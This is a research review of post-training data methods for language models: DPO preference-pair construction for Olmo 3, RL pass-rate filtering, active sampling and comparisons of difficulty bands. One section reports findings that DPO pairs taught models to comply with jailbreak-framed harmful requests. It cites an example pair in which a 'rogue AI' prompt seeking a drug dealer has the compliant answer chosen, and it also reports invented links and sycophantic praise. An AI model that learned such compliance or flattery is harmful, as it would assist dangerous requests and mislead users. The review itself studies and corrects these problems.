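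A more direct test used nine models, ranked in three tiers by benchmark score, to write the answers, still with no judge. Compared with the average single pair of models, this raised Gemma 2 2B's average gain from 0.82 to 2.00 points and Qwen2 1.5B's from 0.55 to 1.45. A third model improved slightly and a fourth didn't. All four stayed well below their results with the judged data. Using more models therefore seems to close part of the gap, and the lack of a judge may explain much of the rest.

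### Adding judged pairs for Olmo 3 Instruct

For Instruct, Ai2 combined pairs from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B (this time without reasoning traces) with pairs ranked by GPT-4.1. At first, the ranked pairs didn't improve the average score, even though the team had updated the OLMo 2 pipeline with a newer judge and better models to write the answers. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that nearly all the answers had become good, leaving too little contrast between chosen and rejected ones.

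They made two changes. First, they took exactly two of the four answers to each prompt from a list of weaker models. Random sampling would have included two or more answers from those models only about a third of the time. Second, they always used the lowest-scoring answer as the rejected one. In the table, BBH is BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, and AlpacaEval uses a judge to compare chat answers.

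| Preference data | Average of nine benchmarks | BBH | MATH | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 51.9 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 83.2 | 23.8 |
| OLMo 2's pairs | 55.5 | 55.6 | 71.3 | 84.5 | 35.2 |
| Judged pairs, updated pipeline | 55.4 | 51.2 | 72.2 | 80.8 | 47.5 |
| With weak models always included | 56.3 | 50.4 | 71.6 | 81.9 | 44.4 |
| With the worst answer rejected as well | 57.4 | 53.6 | 72.6 | 82.3 | 47.0 |
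| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B only | 57.6 | 49.5 | 79.1 | 78.6 | 46.1 |
| Both kinds of pair | 60.4 | 66.9 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 49.8 |

Judged pairs and size-based pairs gave almost the same average score, but size-based pairs did better in mathematics and judged pairs did better at following instructions. Using both kept most of each advantage. These results also fit the explanation of Curci and colleagues, since the judged pairs came from more than 20 models, which would have weakened any shortcut based on the styles of only two models.

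The size of the combined gain is doubtful, though, because most of the rise from 57.6 to 60.4 comes from a 17.4-point jump on BBH. Without BBH, the gain is about 1 point. Other tests in the same project suggest that jumps of this size can have odd causes. A coding score fell from 68.5 to 51.0 when the team removed safety prompts from an earlier mix, and to 51.7 when it added more coding prompts. Changes in how the model formats its answers could cause such swings. Ettinger and colleagues also don't say whether the runs in the table used equal numbers of pairs, although they found that too many pairs can lower some scores.

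In both kinds of data the chosen answer tended to be longer, which gave the model a shortcut to learn, so Ai2 limited the difference in length to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn pairs. This lowered some mathematics scores after DPO, but after reinforcement learning the model did better than one trained without the limit. Ettinger and colleagues think a concise model makes better use of the 8,000 tokens it had for each attempt.

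### Six correct attempts out of eight

For reinforcement learning, Ai2 assembled about 105,000 prompts in mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat. The DPO version of the 7-billion-parameter Think model attempted each problem eight times, at the sampling temperature used in training. The team removed problems that the model solved six or more times, a pass rate above 62.5%.

Nvidia had used the same threshold for Llama-Nemotron but measured pass rates with a smaller model. Ai2 measured them with the checkpoint it was about to train, so the scores were up to date when training began. Like Nvidia's, Ai2's filter removes many problems that would have given a gradient, since only 10% of Olmo's groups of eight answers would be all correct at a pass rate of 75%.

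Ettinger and colleagues set no lower cutoff on the pass rate, but they halved the number of problems from eight mathematics and puzzle tasks that were especially hard for the model. Before filtering by pass rate, they applied two other filters to particular subjects.

For each chat prompt taken from Tülu 3, the team had a fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B model write eight answers and measured their word overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. It dropped prompts whose average overlap was below 0.1 or above 0.8. The average serves as a difficulty score, but it also depends on how many ways there are to word a good answer. For example, "Write a poem about autumn" would get a low overlap however capable the model is.

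For much of the code data, GPT-4.1 wrote a solution and a set of tests. Ai2 kept a problem if the solution passed more than 80% of the tests, and deleted the tests it failed. This keeps problems that have only a few bad tests. But if the solution has a bug, it also deletes the correct tests that caught the bug, so an attempt with the same bug earns full reward.

For the 32-billion-parameter model, the team didn't have the time or compute to measure pass rates again, so it reused the problems it had filtered for the smaller model. The team skipped the filter for Instruct, which trained on easier problems and was meant for general use. In another experiment, which applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, the team removed only the mathematics problems that were solved in all eight attempts.

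### Refilling the batch during training

Pass rates measured in advance become outdated, and the reused ones were never accurate for the larger model. Ai2's second filter, which it calls active sampling, works during training. A set of machines keeps generating attempts in groups of eight. As each group arrives, the system drops it if all its rewards are the same and sends out another prompt, until the batch is full of groups that provide a gradient.

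Active sampling is a version of the dynamic sampling in DAPO, which Ettinger and colleagues describe as generating three times as many prompts as a batch needs. If 45.8% of groups are mixed, the share that Ellison and colleagues measured on mathematics problems, active sampling would need about 140 groups on average to fill a batch of 64, while DAPO's method would generate 192. The reduction matters because the team used roughly 5 times as much compute to generate attempts as to train the larger model, and 14 times as much for the smaller one. Removing solved problems beforehand saves more compute.

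Ai2 also changed how much each group counts by calculating the advantage as the reward minus the group's average, without dividing by the standard deviation. In a group with one success in eight, the absolute advantages sum to 1.75, compared with 4 in a group with four successes. The hard group therefore has 44% of the balanced group's influence, whereas it would have 66% with the division. Ai2 thus filters towards harder problems but gives the hardest ones less weight in each update.

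The published comparisons cover only some of these choices.

| Choice | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff of 62.5% | None with unfiltered problems or another cutoff | Unknown |
| Checkpoint used to measure pass rates | The SFT model trained on problems filtered by its own pass rates or by the DPO model's | Similar performance |
| Active sampling | Mathematics training from the base model, with and without it | Full batches and a much steadier loss |
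| Word-overlap filter for chat | None | Unknown |
| Reusing the smaller model's problems | None | Unknown |

The second comparison also suggests that problems near the cutoff don't matter much, at least for the SFT model. The DPO model solves more problems, so filtering with it removes extra ones that the SFT model could still have learned from, but leaving them out made little difference.

Active sampling clearly keeps batches full. But Ettinger and colleagues show its effect on the training loss and not on benchmark scores, so we don't know how much it improves the finished model. They also had to limit their experiments overall because each run took so long.

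A longer run on the same data brought large gains. Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement, updated in December 2025, reports that the team trained the larger Think model for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. The resulting model, Olmo 3.1, gained more than 5 points on AIME and more than 20 on IFBench, a harder test of following instructions. At 128 prompts per step, its 2,300 steps used about 294,000 groups, nearly three for every prompt in the dataset, and scores were still rising when Ai2 stopped. By then, the initial pass rates must have had little relation to the model's ability, so active sampling must have done most of the selecting.

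### Tracing unwanted behaviour to individual pairs

Choosing pairs by model size or a judge's score doesn't reveal what else a model might learn from them. *Predictive Data Debugging*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire in June 2026, describes a method for predicting this before training. Researchers run a preference dataset through a model and record which of the model's internal concepts are active for the chosen and rejected answers. DPO is likely to strengthen concepts that appear more with the chosen answers, and researchers can then look up the pairs responsible.

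The full paper, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), tests the predictions by training Llama 3.1 8B on Ai2's Dolci pairs. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how far different behaviours changed. A version of the method that makes predictions for particular kinds of prompt was less accurate.

The most serious finding was that DPO on Dolci made models more willing to answer harmful requests, especially those presented as fiction. In one pair, the prompt casts the model as a rogue AI in a world without ethics and asks it to find a dealer for an illegal substance. The chosen answer complies, and the rejected one refuses. Goodfire mostly trained Llama models, but Ai2 reports the same regression in Olmo in its own September 2026 account of the work.

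Ai2's evaluations of the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model had shown signs of it. On a test that wraps harmful requests in a well-known jailbreak template, refusals fell from 90.0% after SFT to 82.9% after DPO. The average safety score still rose from 89.5 to 89.9 because the model improved on other tests, partly by answering more of the harmless requests that merely look dangerous. Some of the drop in refusals was therefore an improvement, which makes the harmful part harder to notice in an average.

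Delta learning could easily produce such pairs. If the larger model complies with a jailbreak and the smaller one refuses, the refusal becomes the rejected answer without a judge checking either response. But Goodfire doesn't say whether the bad pairs came from the size rule or from GPT-4.1, and judged data has the same fault. Goodfire's earlier study, *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, found that training OLMo 2 7B on its judged pairs also led it to comply with harmful requests it had previously refused. Removing the pairs that Goodfire's detector flagged cut this behaviour by 63% without lowering general performance. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs cut it by 78%, which suggests that many of them had been labelled the wrong way round.

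The results of Goodfire's fixes for Dolci varied with the behaviour:

| Behaviour after DPO | Result of the fix |
|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests presented as fiction | Refusals restored, with similar gains in general performance |
| Inventing web links, especially on sensitive topics | Partly reduced |
| Praising users for nonsensical ideas about physics | Not fully removed |
| Mentioning goblins, which Goodfire had planted in the data as a test | Removed |

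The planted goblins are the clearest test because Goodfire knew the cause. A model trained on the altered data mentioned goblins in about half its answers, and the method found the source. But a planted word is unusually easy to trace. Invented links look helpful, and many good answers contain real links, so there may be no small set of pairs to delete. Goodfire expects to need rewritten data or further training to fix invented links. It also sells a product based on the method.

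Some of what it found would have been hard to test for in advance. In one group of pairs, the prompts are requests for fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and the fish die. The chosen answers write the scene in detail, the rejected ones politely decline, and after DPO the model wrote such stories enthusiastically. Praise for bad physics would also have been hard to catch, because overall tests of flattery showed almost no change. Both groups of pairs had passed Ai2's filters for topic, identity and format, none of which compares how the chosen and rejected answers behave.

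## Controlled tests of difficulty filtering by other open projects

Ai2 filtered Olmo 3's problems by pass rate but did not publish a run on the unfiltered problems. In its CrossThink experiment, Nvidia trained one model on all questions and another on the difficult ones, but such direct comparisons are rare among the large pipelines. Several smaller open projects have made them, and two of these projects also compared one range of pass rates with another.

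### INTELLECT-2: a rising training reward

Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, in May 2025. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a preliminary test on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers. The reward barely rose when the team trained this model with GRPO on a public mathematics dataset, but it rose clearly when they kept only the problems that the model had solved in one to four of eight attempts.

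However, the two reward curves cover different problems. Suppose the model always solves half of the full set, never solves 30%, and solves the remaining 20% three times in ten. If training doubles its success rate on those remaining problems, the average reward rises from 30% to 60% on the filtered set but only from 56% to 62% on the full set. The full-set curve could therefore look nearly flat even if the model learned just as much. Training on the full set probably did slow learning, because most of its groups would have given no gradient, but the curves can't show by how much. Jaghouar and colleagues give no benchmark scores for this test. Scoring both models on the same held-out problems would have made the comparison fair.

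The same 7-billion-parameter model filtered the data for INTELLECT-2 itself, which started from QwQ-32B, a much stronger model. QwQ may almost always solve a problem that the small model solves half the time. A second filter, much like Olmo 3's active sampling, dealt with this during training.

INTELLECT-2 also had less reason to drop easy problems. Each prompt specified a target reasoning length, and the reward fell by 0.0003 for each token above or below it. An answer that missed the target by 1,000 tokens lost 0.3, so the model could still have learned to control its reasoning length from problems it always solved.

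### SWE-Master: removing issues that the teachers always solve

In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested difficulty filtering in SFT. They had two teacher models attempt software issues, with 3 to 12 attempts at each, and dropped every issue on which all attempts passed or all failed. They then fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on successful attempts at the remaining issues. It solved 57.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for a model trained on a random sample of all successful attempts.

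Neither training set included issues that the teachers never solved, because there were no successful attempts to imitate. The comparison therefore tests only the removal of issues that the teachers always solved. Removing these can help because easy issues yield the most successful attempts and could otherwise dominate the training data.

The filtering also changed the mix of sources. The last column shows how many examples remained after the difficulty filter and some format and length checks.

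| Source | Type of issue | Successful attempts | Kept for SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | Real | 5,685 | 2,948 |
| SWE-rebench | Real | 10,861 | 7,157 |
| R2E-Gym | Synthetic | 18,398 | 2,462 |
| SWE-smith | Synthetic | 17,901 | None listed |

Real issues made up 31% of the successful attempts and 80% of the final set. SWE-bench Verified consists of real issues, so the model may have improved because its training data looked more like the test. Song and colleagues don't say whether the random sample had the same size or mix of sources as the final set. A random sample with the same number of examples from each source as the final set would have removed this confound.

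The 3.6-point gain is 18 of 500 issues and appears to come from one training run per model. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 3 points. Testing both models on the same issues reduces this error but doesn't reduce the variation between training runs.

*NebulaExp-8B* (2026), a report by the Chinese company ZTE, compares hard, medium and easy SFT sets, each with 75,000 examples selected from a pool of 150,000 mathematics examples. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen base model trained on the hard set averaged 43.1 over six benchmarks, compared with 40.4 for the medium set and 39.6 for the easy set. A set of the same size chosen for long reasoning did better still, with 46.6. ZTE's difficulty grades combine the base model's pass rate with the lengths of the prompt and answer, so the hard set may have done well partly because its answers were longer.

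### OCRia-1: a filter that the developers dropped

OCRia-1 is a 4-billion-parameter model that transcribes images of document pages. Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (*OCRia-1 Technical Report*, 2026) tested a filter for its reinforcement learning stage. They had the SFT model transcribe each candidate page eight times and set aside the 6,096 pages on which the samples agreed. The model already transcribed 4,713 of these correctly and did badly every time on 1,215. They attributed the agreement on the other 168 to suspect reference transcriptions.

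The model trained on the remaining pages scored higher than one trained on the full corpus at both measured checkpoints, but its lead was smaller at the second. The two models also improved on different aspects of transcription. Rangapur and colleagues judged the results mixed and trained the released model on all 11,234 pages, including the 3,473 that the filter would have removed.

They give no scores for this comparison, so it is weak evidence either way. The narrowing lead fits Singh and colleagues' finding that selecting problems near a 50% success rate mostly sped up early learning. The filter may also suit this task poorly. OCRia-1's reward gives partial credit and combines 34 terms for features such as table cells, chart values and formatting. Eight transcriptions of a page can be about equally good overall and still differ in formatting, so a page that looks useless by its total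 reward might still teach the model something.

Consistent failure was also a weaker sign of a bad reference here than of a bad test in software. References were suspect on 12% of the pages where the samples agreed but were incorrect, while tests were faulty in 74% of the SWE-Gym tasks that a model never solved.

### Comparing pass-rate bands

The table shows how much the chosen bands differ.

| Project | Pass rates kept | Comparison |
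|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron | 0 to 5 of 8 | None with another band |
| Olmo 3 | 0 to 5 of 8 | None with another band |
| INTELLECT-2 | 1 to 4 of 8 | Full set only |
| ZTE's model | Above 0% and below 100% | Two narrower bands and the full set |

Lambert lists INTELLECT-2 among the models that used some form of the common 20–80% rule, but its band stops at 50%.

*AgentOmnia* (2026), a report from Huawei Cloud on training agents, describes sampling tasks evenly across pass rates from 0% to 80%. It reports no test of another range. Training can use tasks that the model never solves because each task comes with a recorded correct solution. If all eight attempts at a 30-turn task fail, the model tries again from the end of the sixth recorded turn, then from the twelfth, and so on until an attempt succeeds. As the model improves, the starting point moves back towards the beginning. The recorded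 solutions also make it less likely that a task with a 0% pass rate is impossible.

Theory gives little help in choosing between easier and harder pass-rate bands. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) shows that four measures of how informative a group of rollouts is all peak at a pass rate of 50%. One measure counts the pairs of one success and one failure. A group of eight has 16 such pairs with four successes and 12 with either two or six. This count is symmetric around 50%, so it gives no reason to prefer 20–50% to 50–80%. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a lower bound on what a problem can teach that has the same symmetry, and it leaves the choice between balanced cutoffs, such as 20–80%, and one-sided ones, such as 0–60%, to experiment.

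ZTE ran the most complete experiment of this kind. Each run in *NebulaExp-8B* made four passes over 10,000 problems in mathematics, code and instruction following. The last column of the table shows ZTE's averages recalculated without AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems.

| Problems used | Average of 11 benchmarks | AIME 2025 | Average without AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 59.9 | 31.9 | 62.7 |
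| Above 0%, below 100% | 60.2 | 26.8 | 63.6 |
| At least 50%, below 100% | 59.4 | 29.3 | 62.4 |
| Above 0%, below 50% | 60.7 | 33.8 | 63.4 |
| Easier problems first, then harder ones | 60.4 | 28.3 | 63.6 |

ZTE concludes that training on the harder problems alone works best, but the harder band leads only because of its AIME 2025 score. Without that benchmark, it scores slightly below the wide band and the curriculum. The easier band comes last either way, so the evidence against training only on problems the model usually solves is somewhat better than the evidence for training only on harder ones. ZTE reports one run per setting.

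ZTE measured pass rates for the code problems with only two attempts each, so the only possible values are 0%, 50% and 100%. No code problem can fall strictly between 0% and 50%, and ZTE doesn't explain how it filled the code share of the harder set. Yet the harder set gave the best score on the coding benchmark, 25.5, and the easier set gave the worst, 19.2.

All five runs also ended below the 61.0 that ZTE reports for the SFT model before reinforcement learning. Most of the shortfall comes from one logic benchmark, where the SFT model scored 61.5 and the five runs scored about 52. The runs may have started from an earlier checkpoint, or training may have damaged this skill. ZTE used the wide band for the final model. Doubling the group size to ten attempts raised the average by 0.9 points but made training take about 70% longer. Switching from the wide band to the harder one raised the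 average by 0.5 points.

*QUBRIC* (2026) tests bands on open-ended questions, where written criteria replace a reference answer. Its default band of 20–50% did best on both parts of ArenaHard, a benchmark of chat prompts. On a legal benchmark, all three bands it tried scored within 1.6 points of each other. Removing the filter lowered the score on ArenaHard's hard prompts by 6.8 points. The paper concludes that having a filter matters much more than the exact band. Differences in dataset size confound the comparison between bands, because the weakest band, 10–30%, contained only 3,500 examples and the default had about 8,000.

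Small differences between difficulty bands would be hard to detect because measured pass rates are noisy. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,023 mathematics problems, using a 10% pass-rate cutoff to identify the hard ones. With 8 to 16 attempts per problem, only 63% to 73% of the problems identified as hard in either of two measurements were identified as hard in both. The paper estimates that 90% overlap would take 242 attempts per problem.

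### Filtering in advance or during training

A filter applied before training depends on pass rates that go out of date during training. Suppose training multiplies the odds of success on every problem by four. The table shows the share of groups of eight attempts in which every attempt gets the same reward.

| Pass rate at the start | Uniform groups at the start | Pass rate later | Uniform groups later |
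|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 17% | 22% |
| 20% | 17% | 50% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 80% | 17% |
| 80% | 17% | 94% | 62% |

A 20–80% pass-rate filter applied at the start of training would discard problems with a 5% pass rate, although they later become useful, and keep those at 80%, most of whose groups are later wasted. A band chosen in advance should therefore be lower than one applied during training, and lower still for a long run. This justifies the one-sided cutoffs of Llama-Nemotron and Olmo 3 better than the symmetric theory does. In a short run, or one that barely improves the model, filtering in advance and filtering during training should select much the same problems.

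Models don't improve evenly across subjects. *FADE* (2026) reports that algebra skills rose steeply in the first 150 steps of a run while geometry skills lagged. A difficulty band that suits both subjects at first would soon be too easy in algebra. *FADE* also finds that running averages of past pass rates are slow to reflect the model's progress, so a filter that uses them treats mastered problems as still useful. Filtering on the current group of attempts avoids this delay.

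A model can sometimes solve problems that earned no reward in a training run, which is another reason to postpone some of the filtering. Chakma and colleagues examined a rule that excluded 218 problems because they produced no reward in at least one of five training runs. When they sampled 128 answers to each problem, the model solved 116 of the 218 at least once.

Filtering in advance mainly saves compute, but only if the team reuses the measurements over enough training passes. Suppose a filter removes half the problems, and both the measurement and each training group take eight attempts per problem. For each problem in the original pool, filtering in advance then takes eight attempts to measure and an average of four per training pass. Generating every group and discarding those whose attempts all get the same score takes eight per pass. The two methods take the same number of attempts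 over two passes, and filtering in advance takes fewer from the third. Measuring with a smaller model, as in INTELLECT-2, can reduce the compute further, but its pass rates match the trained model's less closely.

Filtering during training is harder when the reward has several parts. Rangapur and colleagues tried keeping batches in which the samples disagreed on one objective. That objective gained a larger share of the gradient, but the signal for the others weakened.
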